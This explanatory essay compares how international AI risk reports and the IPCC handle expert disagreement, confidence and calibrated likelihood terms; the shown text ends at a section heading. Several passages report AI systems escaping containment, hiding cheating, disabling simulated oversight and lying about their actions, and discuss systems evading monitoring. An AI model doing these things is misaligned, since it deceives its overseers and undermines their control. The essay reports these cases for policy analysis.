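# Reporting expert disagreement instead of consensus in international AI risk reports

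## The international reports on AI risk and what governments asked of them

The International AI Safety Report is a series in which independent experts assess, for governments, what the most advanced AI systems can do, what risks they pose and how to manage those risks. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a Turing Award winner. The series grew out of a 2023 summit of governments, and its second full edition came out in February 2026. Bengio also co-chairs a United Nations panel that has a wider brief and published a preliminary report in July 2026.

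The 96 contributors to Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the first full edition, wrote that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". Two of the largest disagreements are about how fast AI will advance and how likely people are to lose control of it. On both, the contributors gave governments a range of views, whereas the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, usually gives an agreed finding with a stated level of confidence. The difference is one of degree, since both bodies report some agreed findings and some ranges of views.

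### What a scientific assessment is

A scientific assessment is a report in which appointed experts judge the existing research for governments, without doing new research or recommending policies.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) cites a study that found that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months. Making such a measurement is new research. Assessors then judge whether the measurement is sound, whether other evidence supports it, and what it implies about risk.

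An assessor may not recommend policy, but the same person can do so in other work. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) sets out 15 goals for regulators and compares how far seven jurisdictions are from meeting them. Stephen Casper also belongs to the writing group of the International AI Safety Report, which is an assessment and recommends no policy.

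People sign an open letter because they already agree with it, and those who disagree don't sign. In July 2026, *AISN #77*, a newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, described one such letter, which called for action on the economic disruption that AI might soon cause (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). By contrast, governments want the team writing an assessment to include people of varied expertise and nationality, which also brings differences of opinion.

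### From Bletchley Park to the second report

The UK government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had proposed a global expert panel the week before. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Sunak named the IPCC as his inspiration and said that its founders had meant it "to reach international science consensus".

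The written commission was looser than the speech and did not use the word "consensus". In the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), the countries at the summit agreed to support a report that would summarise existing research, identify priorities for further research and help build a "shared science-based understanding" of the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems. They ruled out new material and policy recommendations. A report can build a shared understanding by explaining exactly where experts disagree, which would satisfy the commission but might well disappoint someone who had heard only the speech.

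The UK commissioned Bengio as chair and provided a secretariat, which it will continue to provide until the participating countries agree on a long-term international home, according to the page for the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). A writing team drafts the text and has full discretion over its content. An Expert Advisory Panel nominated by governments and international organisations comments on drafts, as do senior researchers who advise the team. Some nominees are academics, such as China's in 2025, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and others are officials, such as the United States' that year, Saif M. Khan of the Department of Commerce. The expert count that accompanies each edition covers all of these groups, so most of the people counted advised on the text rather than writing it.

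*International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) came out as an interim report in May 2024, six months after governments commissioned it and in time for the next summit, in Seoul. Its 75 experts included people nominated by 30 countries, the EU and the UN. They described research on the subject as "not yet settled science".

The first full report was published in January 2025, ahead of a summit in Paris. It involved 96 experts, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) was among the nominating bodies. The team had stopped writing on 5 December 2024. Before publication, OpenAI released early test results for a new model, o3, which made part of the text out of date, and Bengio had to add a note. He wrote that, on one test of abstract reasoning, the model had achieved a breakthrough that many experts, including himself, had until recently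 thought out of reach.

The team responded by publishing more often. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, 2025), the first of two "key updates", explained in October that a yearly report could not keep pace with a field that can change significantly within months or even weeks. It covered new capabilities and their implications for risk. The second update, in November, covered technical safeguards and risk management.

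Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second full report with over 100 experts in February 2026, shortly before a summit in India. They made two changes relevant to disagreement. They used new work by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute to give more specific scenarios and forecasts, which departs slightly from the rule against new material. They also narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and dropped topics such as bias, privacy and copyright. The 2025 contributors had listed bias and privacy violations among the well-established harms, so the narrower report concentrates on matters where there is less evidence and experts are more likely to disagree.

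The nominating countries also changed slightly. The 2026 list has 29 countries and does not include the United States, which had a nominee on the panel for both earlier reports.

### The United Nations panel

UN member states agreed in the Global Digital Compact in September 2024 to create a scientific panel on AI, and the General Assembly settled its terms in August 2025, according to Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General launches call for candidates for AI Scientific Panel*. The panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. Bengio chairs it with the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa. Its members include Balaraman Ravindran, India's nominee to Bengio's Expert Advisory Panel, and Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, two of the senior advisers to the International AI Safety Report. The two bodies have different mandates, but because they share some people, they are not wholly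 independent samples of expert opinion.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, by contrast, describes its mandate as documenting "international scientific consensus and disagreements" while staying relevant to policy without prescribing it. Its scope is also much wider, covering education, agriculture, human rights, culture and children's safety as well as security. The United Nations (2026) released the panel's preliminary report on 1 July, days before governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel plans shorter briefs on fast-moving issues. According to the page for its *Preliminary Report*, the next annual report is due in New York in May 2027.

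At the report's launch, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). This was a political leader's advice and not part of the assessment. The panel's terms do not allow it to prescribe policy in the same way.

### General-purpose AI, timelines and loss of control

General-purpose AI is AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks. The systems behind chatbots are a familiar example, because the same system can summarise a contract, write a program and answer a question about chemistry. A program that can only play chess does not qualify. Bengio and colleagues define the term broadly enough to include models that predict the structure of many classes of molecules, because researchers can adapt them to a range of other tasks. Much of the recent concern is about AI agents, which are systems that plan and act towards a goal with little human oversight.

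Timelines are estimates of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. The level matters as much as the date, because two experts who expect the same future will give different dates if one has in mind a system that passes professional exams and the other a system that can do the whole of a professional's job. A careful timeline also gives a spread of probabilities rather than a single year. For instance, an expert might put the chance at 10% by 2028 and 50% by 2035, and a journalist who reports only "2035" leaves out most of that estimate.

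Loss of control refers to scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities to pose such a risk, though they were improving in relevant areas such as autonomous operation. *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, given on 23 September that year, described agents that had escaped containment, launched cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide cheating. Such incidents are evidence about the risk, but they do not meet the definition as long as people can still stop the agents without extreme cost. Experts can agree on the facts of an incident and still disagree about how much closer it brings loss of control.

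### Disagreement and uncertainty

Disagreement is a difference of opinion between experts, while uncertainty is what one or all of them do not know. People often mistakenly use the two words interchangeably.

A government asks ten experts for the probability that some event will happen by 2035. If all ten answer 50%, they agree completely, though each is as uncertain as possible. The average is also 50% if five answer 1% and five answer 99%, but then each expert is nearly certain and the group disagrees almost as much as it could. An official who sees only the average cannot tell these cases apart. The standard deviation, which measures how far answers typically lie from their average, is zero in the first case and 49 percentage points in the second.

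The official should react differently to each group. If all ten experts answer 50%, the official has reason to prepare for both outcomes, and an eleventh opinion will probably not add much. If the experts are split, the official already knows that half of them will turn out badly wrong, and would benefit from learning what each half knows or assumes that the other does not. The difference is even clearer if the government has decided to take precautions against anything with a probability above 10%, because all ten of the agreeing experts put the event above that threshold and only five of the split group do.

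In practice, experts can disagree and be individually unsure at the same time. The 2024 interim report mixes the two. Bengio and his fellow contributors wrote of "considerable uncertainty about the rate of future progress", then explained that some experts thought a slowdown by far the most likely course while others thought extremely rapid progress possible or likely. Readers learn from this that experts disagree, but little about how sure any of them is.

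### The evidence dilemma

Governments have to make decisions while these questions remain open, a problem that Bengio and his fellow contributors called the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. If a government acts early, on thin evidence, its measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but if it waits for stronger evidence, society may be unprepared or the harm may no longer be preventable. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues strengthened the case against haste by adding that early measures could be harmful and that ineffective ones could become entrenched.

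AI companies have already had to decide what to do when the evidence was inconclusive. After testing new models in 2025, several companies could not rule out that the models might help novices develop biological weapons, but they had no proof that the models would. They released the models with additional safeguards, accepting some drawbacks in order to act early.

The severity of the dilemma depends partly on whether AI capabilities advance in sudden leaps, and experts disagree about this. Bengio and the other contributors to the 2025 edition wrote that waiting might make mitigation impossible because of such leaps. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper on artificial general intelligence, Google DeepMind researchers accept that early precautions are more likely to backfire and that waiting for conclusive evidence is not viable where harms are severe. However,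 they argue that progress does not usually come in large jumps so long as inputs such as computing power grow steadily. If they are right, developers can safely put off addressing some risks until the relevant capabilities are close.

Casper and colleagues warn that too high a standard of proof leads regulators to neglect some risks altogether, and that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries once used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. They want governments to begin with measures that produce evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) similarly argues that well-made policy can speed up scientific understanding. Neither approach helps much when a decision must be made before the new evidence is available.

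The UN panel has adopted the term but emphasizes the danger of waiting. It says that policymakers need evidence to decide well, but that by the time they have it, it may be too late. Readers have to infer the danger of acting early.

Both sides of the argument over how to report disagreement appeal to this dilemma, because assessors face it too. Those who want governments to see the range of views can argue that stating a firm finding on thin evidence is also acting early, and that the finding may be wrong within months, as the o3 results made part of the 2025 text look dated. Those who want agreed findings can reply that ministers have to choose now, and that a list of opinions leaves ministers to weigh them when they are the least equipped to do so. The 2023 commission asked for a synthesis of existing knowledge but gave no instruction for cases where experts interpret that knowledge differently.

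## How the International AI Safety Report describes disagreement

On 1 February 2024, three months after the summit, the UK government published the project's rules, *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). The eighth paragraph says that reports should "clearly state where expert consensus exists". They must also tell readers "where and why there is disagreement" among experts more widely, and describe the debate objectively.

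So the writers are following a rule when they give governments a range of views. Because it includes the word "why", the rule requires them to explain why experts differ as well as report that they do. But it does not define what share of experts makes a consensus, who counts as an expert, or which words should indicate each degree of agreement. The writers decide these matters sentence by sentence, with uneven results.

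### Agreement on the text

Other rules cover disagreement inside the project's Expert Advisory Panel, which meets at least twice while a report is being prepared. Under paragraphs 31 to 33, the Chair and the secretariat first try to bring panel members to consensus on the content. If the meetings don't produce consensus, the Chair decides. Members then receive a near-final version, and any member who still disagrees may add a dissent note in a footnote or an appendix.

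Panel members can agree on the text without agreeing about AI. A member who thinks loss of control is likely and another who thinks it is absurd can both accept the sentence "experts disagree about the likelihood of loss of control", since both know it is true. The Chair also does not have to make the wording vaguer to secure agreement. Paragraph 17 gives the Chair the final say on content, "including wording in the final version", so no nominee can block a sentence. The drawback is that the range of views in the report depends heavily on the Chair's judgement of which positions to include.

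In the interim report of May 2024, Bengio printed two notes on a page headed "Differing views". Both came from Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland, Ireland's nominee. In the first, Seoighe called the report's general tone excessively negative. The report did acknowledge that the future of AI was not predetermined, but Seoighe feared that its language would make the outlook seem bleak whatever anyone did, which could weaken its effect on policymakers. In the second, Seoighe asked that future editions assess the effects of generative AI on education, democratic processes and the information ecosystem, and cover regulatory approaches as well as technical ones. Seoighe also asked for a discussion of human rights assessments, calling its absence "a significant omission".

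Seoighe objected to the report's emphasis and scope but did not dispute its claims about the likelihood of loss of control or the pace of progress. In the next edition, published in January 2025, Bengio and the other contributors seem to reply. They warned that uncertainty "can evoke fatalism and make AI appear as something that happens to us", and wrote that most of the time, in most applications, AI helps people and organisations to be more effective. They did not credit Seoighe for either passage.

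The other 31 members of the 2024 panel recorded no dissent, but that does not mean they all agreed with the text. Some may have got the changes they wanted at the meetings. Others may have thought a public note was not worth the trouble, especially the officials, whose signed dissent could look like their government's position. Under the rules, members of the writing group and senior advisers could not add such a note. They share credit for the report, and each edition includes a disclaimer that the text should not be taken as the view of any individual contributor.

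Neither full edition has a page of differing views. A list of acronyms immediately follows the conclusion of the 2025 edition, and a glossary follows that of the 2026 edition. The rules also allow dissent in a footnote, but the loss-of-control sections of both editions contain no dissenting footnotes. Paragraph 15 of the 2024 procedures limits them to the interim report and the January 2025 edition, so panel members could have added notes to that edition.

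The panel's stated role has since narrowed. The first key update, published in October 2025, added a sentence saying that the panel had "provided technical feedback only". The second update, a month later, and the 2026 edition both repeat it. In describing their process, Bengio and colleagues list the panel as one group of reviewers alongside senior advisers, companies and civil society organisations. They say the team considers all the reviewers' comments and incorporates them "where appropriate", but do not mention seeking consensus among panel members.

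### Three editions compared

The wording on the two largest disagreements has changed with each edition, as has the contributors' description of their own differences.

| | May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of loss of control | "implausible", "likely", or "low-likelihood risks that deserve consideration" | "implausible", "likely to occur", or "a modest-likelihood risk that warrants attention" | "implausible", or "sufficiently likely that they merit attention" |
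| Pace of progress | Experts "variously support" slow, rapid or extremely rapid advances | "Both expert opinions and available evidence support each of these trajectories" | Progress could "slow or plateau", "continue at current rates" or "accelerate dramatically" |
| Contributors' own differences | "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major" | The same words | "differ on some points" |

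Between 2024 and 2025, the middle position on loss of control changed from "low-likelihood" to "modest-likelihood". Most readers would take that as an increase. Readers can't tell from the text whether experts had become more worried, the writers had consulted different experts, or someone preferred the word "modest".

The 2025 edition reported that some experts considered loss of control likely, but the 2026 edition no longer mentions them. Bengio and colleagues now describe only two camps, one that finds the scenarios implausible and one that finds them likely enough to merit attention. The second camp could include people who put the chance at 2% and people who put it at 80%.

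The event that experts were assessing changed too. The 2024 edition described loss of control as a situation in which society could no longer meaningfully constrain some AI systems, and the 2025 edition as one with no clear path to regaining control. The loss-of-control section of the 2026 edition requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. An expert could therefore move from "likely" to "implausible" because the definition had become stricter, without changing any belief about AI. The time frame also varied, since the 2025 edition described disagreement about "the next several years" while the 2024 and 2026 editions set no limit. An expert who put the chance at 1% within five years and 30% within fifty might belong to different camps in different editions. Because of these changes, the three descriptions do not show whether expert opinion moved.

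The 2025 edition made a stronger claim about the pace of progress than the 2024 edition. In 2024 the contributors reported that various experts supported the possibility of slow, rapid or extremely rapid progress. In 2025 they added that the available evidence supported each possibility too, which makes a slowdown harder for an official to dismiss as one expert's opinion. Neither edition defined "slowly", so two readers could imagine quite different futures. The 2026 edition is clearer because it compares progress up to 2030 with the current rate. It also extends the low end of the range from slow progress to none.

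### What "some experts" leaves out

Some passages tell the reader almost nothing except that experts disagree. In the conclusion of the interim report, Bengio and the other contributors named large-scale unemployment, AI-enabled terrorism and loss of control as the worst outcomes, and wrote that there was "no consensus among experts about how likely these risks are". An official could learn little from this beyond a reason to distrust anyone who offers a single confident figure.

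More often, the writers set out what "some" experts think and what "others" think, with references. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that some experts believe outcomes as extreme as human extinction are plausible, and cited six works. They cited four works for the opposite view, which rests on the expectation that AI systems will never develop the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The references let a reader look up the arguments, which a bare statement of disagreement does not. But the number of references doesn't show how many experts hold each view, because one expert may have written several of the works and most experts will have written none of them.

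The 2025 edition describes three camps on loss of control, each only as "some", so readers can't tell how large each camp is. The description would be true if, of the edition's 96 contributors, 90 considered loss of control implausible, three considered it likely and three considered it a modest risk. It would also be true if the groups numbered 10, 43 and 43. A minister would want to know which split is closer to the truth.

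The interim report is more informative about disagreement over jobs. It says that "many" economists expected new jobs to offset those lost to AI, and that economists considered a dramatic fall in demand for labour "relatively fringe". This is imprecise, but it tells the reader which view is more common. On loss of control, the closest the report comes to a count is its mention of several hundred AI researchers who signed a statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. That figure covers only people who agreed with the statement, and the report notes that the statement does not explicitly mention loss of control.

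Readers often cannot tell who holds a view. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report quotes "one founding figure in modern machine learning" as arguing that humanity "should not resist succession" by AI, but does not name the person in the text. By contrast, all three editions name Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, who worried about loss of control decades ago. An official might reasonably want to know whether an expert works for an AI company or has studied the particular risk. A diligent reader can find out from the references, but the executive summaries, which busy officials are most likely to read, do not include them.

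Finally, readers do not learn how sure the experts are, because none of the editions gives a probability for "implausible" or "modest-likelihood". One reader may take "modest" to mean 5% and another 30%, and both may be wrong about what the experts meant.

### Explaining the disagreement

The reports are more useful where they explain why experts disagree, as instructed. In the interim report, Bengio and the other contributors began to do this by tracing many disagreements about future risks to different expectations about how fast capabilities would advance, what steps society would take and how well those steps would work. They added that experts had no agreed method for assessing the likelihood of loss of control.

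In the 2025 edition, Bengio and the other contributors separated "passive" loss of control, in which people stop overseeing systems that they trust or cannot follow, from "active" loss of control, in which systems undermine oversight. They wrote that the likelihood of the active kind depended mainly on whether AI systems would gain the capabilities to undermine control and whether they would use them. They also connected this dispute to the one about the pace of progress. If progress was extremely rapid, they could not rule out that systems would have sufficient capabilities within several years, but if it was slower, they considered this unlikely. Connecting the disputes is more helpful than listing opinions on each separately, because a government that has formed a view about pace can draw a conclusion about control.

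In 2026 Bengio and colleagues traced the disagreement to "future AI capabilities, behavioural propensities, and deployment trajectories". A propensity is a tendency to use a capability in a certain way. Deployment matters because even a capable system with harmful tendencies needs an opportunity to do damage. A customer service chatbot has fewer opportunities than a system that can rent computing power or run part of an energy grid.

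Two experts might agree that AI systems will soon be able to evade monitoring, but one might still think loss of control implausible because developers will train the systems well enough that they do not try. Experiments on how systems behave when they detect no monitoring might settle this disagreement, but better evidence about capabilities would not. If the experts differ instead over whether companies will give such systems access to critical infrastructure, the relevant evidence is about business incentives and regulation. The explanation helps a government decide what research to commission. It does not help much in estimating the size of the risk, because the 2026 edition gives no probabilities for the three factors and does not say how many experts take each side.

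Some disagreements are partly about words. For example, researchers disagree about whether large AI models have "emergent" capabilities. The 2025 International AI Safety Report explains that some definitions count a capability as emergent only if it appears suddenly or unpredictably, while others require only that it appear as models grow, without anyone having designed it. Two researchers could therefore look at the same results and give opposite answers. A reader who knows this can set aside the label and focus on the question that matters for policy, which is how far in advance anyone can predict a dangerous capability.

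### Four scenarios without probabilities

The International AI Safety Report includes four OECD scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the first, progress stalls. AI systems quickly do tasks that take people hours, but they still make things up and need substantial human help. In the second, progress slows, and the systems resemble useful assistants that can do limited work on a computer but cannot robustly learn new skills. In the third, progress continues at the recent rapid pace, and AI becomes something like an expert collaborator that can complete many month-long professional tasks in digital environments. In the fourth, progress accelerates until AI systems match or surpass people at cognitive work and can pursue broad strategic goals on their own, though they still lag behind people at most physical tasks.

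The OECD described how AI progress could stall, slow, continue or accelerate. It compared a stall to the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots, and slower progress to antibiotic discovery, which slowed after researchers had made the easier finds. It compared continued progress to the computing power of chips, which doubled about every two years for five decades, and acceleration to DNA sequencing, which improved faster than exponentially after researchers developed new methods.

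The scenarios are less vague than "slowly" and "rapidly" because they describe what AI systems could do. A labour ministry can work out how it would handle retraining in each one. But the 2026 edition calls all four plausible without giving their probabilities. Two experts could both accept that description even if one gave the scenarios, in order from stalling to acceleration, probabilities of 50%, 45%, 4% and 1%, and the other gave them 1%, 4%, 45% and 50%. The layout may lead readers to treat the four as equally likely, which neither expert believes. The description also doesn't help a ministry decide which scenarios to prepare for if it can afford to prepare for only two.

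### The 20% and 8% forecasts

The International AI Safety Report does give probabilities for one point of disagreement, which is how much AI may speed up research on AI itself. A pilot study asked forecasters how likely it was that, in the next few years, AI would advance as much in two years as it did in the six from 2018 to 2024, an average pace three times as fast. AI forecasting experts gave a median answer of 20%, and superforecasters, who are skilled at forecasting across many subjects, gave 8%.

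These figures give information that the phrase "some experts" leaves out. Both groups thought the acceleration would probably not happen, but the specialists considered it two and a half times as likely as the superforecasters did. If a government takes precautions against anything with a probability above 10%, its decision would depend on which group it believed, because at least half the specialists gave a probability above that threshold and at least half the superforecasters gave one below it.

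In the same study, the forecasters' estimate of the chance that progress would triple in speed rose to 18% when they assumed that AI systems outperformed human researchers on month-long research projects. This must refer to the superforecasters, because the specialists' estimate was already higher. The superforecasters therefore doubted that progress would triple in speed even if AI systems reached that level. Evidence that AI systems are approaching it should raise their estimate, but would not on its own bring them close to expecting the acceleration.

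The two forecasts also put an upper limit on the probability of the condition. Let *p* be the probability a forecaster gives to AI systems outperforming people on month-long projects, and *q* the probability they give to the acceleration if that does not happen. The overall forecast is then 0.08 = 0.18*p* + *q*(1 − *p*). Since *q* cannot be negative, *p* can be at most 0.08 ÷ 0.18, or about 44%. This limit holds for an individual who gave exactly these answers, but only roughly for a group, because medians do not have to satisfy the same equation.

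A median does not show how much the people in a group disagree. If the specialists' answers ranged from 1% to 90%, they would differ from each other far more than the two medians do. Bengio and colleagues do not give the spread of answers or the number of forecasters, and they give no deadline more exact than "the next few years".

The other forecasts in the 2026 edition are also about AI capabilities. For example, experts gave a 50% chance that models would correctly answer 55% of a set of undergraduate-level mathematics problems by 2027 and 75% by 2030. No edition gives a probability in its section on loss of control, the subject on which the contributors say opinion "varies greatly".

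### What the reports state as agreed

The reports also contain many agreed findings. In 2024 Bengio and the other contributors reported "broad scientific consensus" that AI capabilities had progressed rapidly on many tasks over the previous five years. They also found broad agreement that researchers should prioritize understanding how general-purpose AI works internally. The 2025 International AI Safety Report described a consensus that a few companies dominated the market for general-purpose AI. It also listed questions on which researchers broadly agreed that progress would help, such as how to measure advances in capabilities and what level of risk should trigger precautions.

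All three editions state that the AI systems of the time could not cause loss of control. The summaries of the 2024 and 2025 editions describe a "broad consensus" on this point. The 2026 edition drops the reference to consensus and states that "current systems lack the capabilities to pose such risks".

The International AI Safety Report supported its finding on loss of control with reasons that readers can check against later evidence. AI agents could not yet operate independently for long periods because they lost track of their progress and often failed to adapt to unexpected obstacles. Models could not reliably complete important steps in copying themselves, such as passing the identity checks needed to rent computing power. In laboratory tests, models had disabled simulated oversight and made false statements about what they had done, but these attempts usually failed in basic ways or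 were easy to detect. Loss of control would require a system to combine several of these abilities over a long period in the real world. If systems overcome these limitations, the finding will no longer hold, even if the report has not yet been revised.

Most of the agreed findings concern the present or the recent past, and most of the reported disagreements concern the future. Some agreed findings are also about the future. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues stated that the computing power, data and algorithmic efficiency behind AI progress could technically keep growing exponentially until around 2030. They also wrote that "most experts expect that AI will continue to improve". A government can plan around these statements even though experts disagree about how fast AI will improve.

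The reports have no fixed scale for expert agreement. They use "broad consensus", "broad agreement", "experts agree" and "most experts", or state a finding without mentioning experts. The 2025 edition uses both "broad consensus" and "experts agree" for the finding that existing systems could not cause loss of control. The next edition stated this finding as fact, and readers could not tell whether the evidence had become stronger or only the wording had changed.

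## How the IPCC reaches agreed findings

The IPCC has the fixed scale that the AI reports lack, and a procedure for authors and governments to agree on every sentence of a summary. The work is slow and labour-intensive. *Four scenarios for an IPCC navigating Artificial Intelligence* (Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues, 2025) reports that the sixth assessment ran from 2015 to 2023 and involved more than 700 selected authors and thousands of expert reviewers. Three working groups divide the subject into physical science, impacts and adaptation, and mitigation.

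### From outline to final draft

Under the IPCC's written procedures (IPCC 2013), an assessment starts with a scoping meeting, at which experts draft an outline. Member governments then decide whether to commission the report, and agree its scope, schedule and budget. Governments can influence the findings years before authors write them, because a topic that the outline omits is harder to cover. *Processes* (De Pryck and Hulme 2022), a set of chapters on how the IPCC works, reports that oil-producing countries have sometimes opposed the term "fossil fuel" in outlines.

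Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, but the elected officers of each working group choose them and may add people nobody nominated. Each team should cover the range of scientific views, because a consensus among people who already agreed would be worth little. It should also normally include at least two authors from developing countries.

Each chapter's authors write a first draft from existing research, giving priority to peer-reviewed work. They may use reports from governments and companies if they check the quality themselves, but not blogs or social media. Outside experts normally have eight weeks to comment on the first draft, and experts and governments have at least eight weeks to comment on the second. Two to four review editors, who did not write the chapter, check that its authors have considered all substantive comments and that the text reflects genuine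 controversies.

Once governments have accepted a report, the IPCC publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' answers, so anyone can check whether the authors ignored an objection. *Expert and Government Review Comments* on a draft summary of the 2013 physical science report runs to 268 pages. In the first entry, China's government asks for a box explaining the terms for confidence and agreement. The authors answer that they explained the terms in two footnotes instead and added a box to the longer Technical Summary.

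### Line-by-line approval

Governments accept the chapters as a balanced whole without debating individual lines, but they approve the summary for policymakers line by line, in a session that usually lasts a week. A sentence passes once nobody objects to it. Authors sit on a podium and respond to delegates' proposed changes. If some delegations cannot agree, the chair may send them to a smaller group, led by one delegate from a developed country and one from a developing country.

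In 2021, Saudi Arabia objected to the word "unequivocally" in a sentence about human influence on the climate. India said that the level of confidence differed between the atmosphere, the ocean and the land. Valérie Masson-Delmotte, who co-chaired the working group, replied that the sentence was a statement of fact, and the authors agreed. Delegates settled on replacing "climate system" with "atmosphere, ocean and land", which made the claim more exact without weakening it.

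Approval means that the summary is consistent with the chapters, so authors have grounds to refuse a change that contradicts the chapters. De Pryck, who has observed approval sessions since 2014, found that governments generally cannot change a statement against the authors' wishes without exposing the IPCC to severe criticism.

Authors have less protection against deletions, because a summary that omits a finding does not contradict it. The philosopher John Broome, an author of the fifth assessment, recalled that governments nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice. The authors threatened to resign, and the two sides agreed the next day. Authors also leave some findings out of the summary because they expect a dispute over them. Readers cannot tell from the summary what was omitted, though they may find it in the chapters.

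Changes to the summary can lead to changes in the longer report. The IPCC's *Technical Summary* (2021) comes with a list of edits to make it consistent with the approved summary. One replaced "about 10 years earlier than the midpoint" with the vaguer "in the early part". The edits did not all weaken the text, since another added a sentence about continued ocean warming, with "very high confidence".

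### What the IPCC means by consensus

Under its governing principles, the IPCC (2013) must use "all best endeavours to reach consensus" when it approves or accepts a report. The principles do not define consensus, but in practice it means that no government still objects, which is a weaker condition than every government believing the text. After approving a 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming, the United States put on record that its approval did not mean it endorsed all the findings.

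If governments cannot reach consensus on a report, they must explain the differing views and record them if asked. Scientific differences belong in the report itself, and differences over policy or procedure belong in the record of the meeting. Governments rarely record their differences in the report. According to De Pryck and Hulme, delegates dislike being named in a summary and generally ask to have their reservations put in the minutes.

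Authors must also record scientifically valid views that they cannot reconcile with the consensus. Review editors must ensure that an annex describes any significant differences that remain. On paper, IPCC authors have as strong a duty to report disagreement as Bengio's team does. The bigger difference is in who can delay the text, because Bengio has the final say on wording, while the chair of an IPCC session has to keep negotiating.

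Governments also try to set the IPCC's timetable by consensus, but in October 2026 they failed for the sixth meeting in a row to agree when to publish the next reports, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). Many want all three working group reports in time for a UN review of climate action in 2028. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia are among those that want the reports on impacts and mitigation to come later. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that on 4 December governments agreed a budget for 2027 but put off talks on the timetable until March.

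### Likelihood and confidence

IPCC authors use calibrated language to express how sure they are. It is a fixed vocabulary with two scales, one of which, the likelihood scale, gives probabilities. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) defined the terms, and the IPCC also used them in its sixth assessment.

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
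|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not | above 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so an outcome with a probability of 97% is likely, very likely and extremely likely. Authors should choose the most informative wording, so a reader can usually take "likely" to mean that the authors were not prepared to write "very likely".

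Authors may base these probabilities on statistics, models or a formal survey of experts. They may not write "about as likely as not" when they do not know. They also should not use it for the average of sharply split estimates, because that would hide the disagreement.

Confidence is a judgement about how well supported a finding is. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency. They rate agreement as low, medium or high. They use these two ratings to choose one of five levels of confidence, from very low to very high. There is no formula for this choice, but more evidence and more agreement should generally lead to higher confidence. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn against reading confidence as a probability.

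If evidence is limited and agreement is low, authors should report those two ratings and give no confidence level. They may also do this in less extreme cases. The 2021 summary, for instance, reports "limited evidence, with medium agreement" that people have contributed to the loss of Antarctic ice.

A single confidence level can hide the reason for doubt. "Medium confidence" may mean that a few studies agree or that many studies conflict. A government might fund more studies in the first case, but in the second it would do better to find out why the existing ones differ. Authors have to explain their ratings in the chapters, but an official who reads only the summary will not see the explanation.

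In the guidance, Mastrandrea and colleagues also suggest that each author write down an estimate before the discussion starts, because groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it. They warn that authors may stick too closely to the figures in earlier reports.

Authors have not always followed the guidance consistently. *Confident, likely, or both*, a study of three IPCC special reports, notes criticism of how they applied it in the fifth assessment and of the unclear distinctions between the scales. Delegates have also exploited the vocabulary. At the 2021 session, Saudi Arabia repeatedly challenged statements that lacked calibrated terms or numbers, which slowed the proceedings. Germany argued several times that statements of fact did not need a qualifier.

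### Decoding a finding

In the 2021 physical science report, the *Summary for Policymakers* (Allan, Arias and colleagues) states that it is "virtually certain" that hot extremes have become more frequent and more intense across most land regions since the 1950s. It states with "high confidence" that human-induced climate change is the main driver.

In the first statement, the authors put the probability that hot extremes have increased in this way at 99% or more. They do not need to state their confidence separately, because the guidance allows a likelihood only where confidence is high or very high. The claim covers only "most land regions", so a region where heatwaves have not become more frequent would not refute it.

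The second statement is about the cause. The summary uses "main driver" to mean that human-induced climate change accounts for more than half of the increase. "High confidence" means that the evidence and agreement behind this are strong, but the authors have not attached a probability, so a journalist could not accurately report it as "90% certain".

Allan and colleagues then write that some recent hot extremes would have been "extremely unlikely" without human influence. This means that such an event would have had a 5% or smaller chance of happening in a climate that people had not altered. It does not mean there is a 5% chance that people did not influence the event. The paragraph ends with links to the chapter sections that support it, so a reader can check all three statements.

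### How readers interpret the likelihood words

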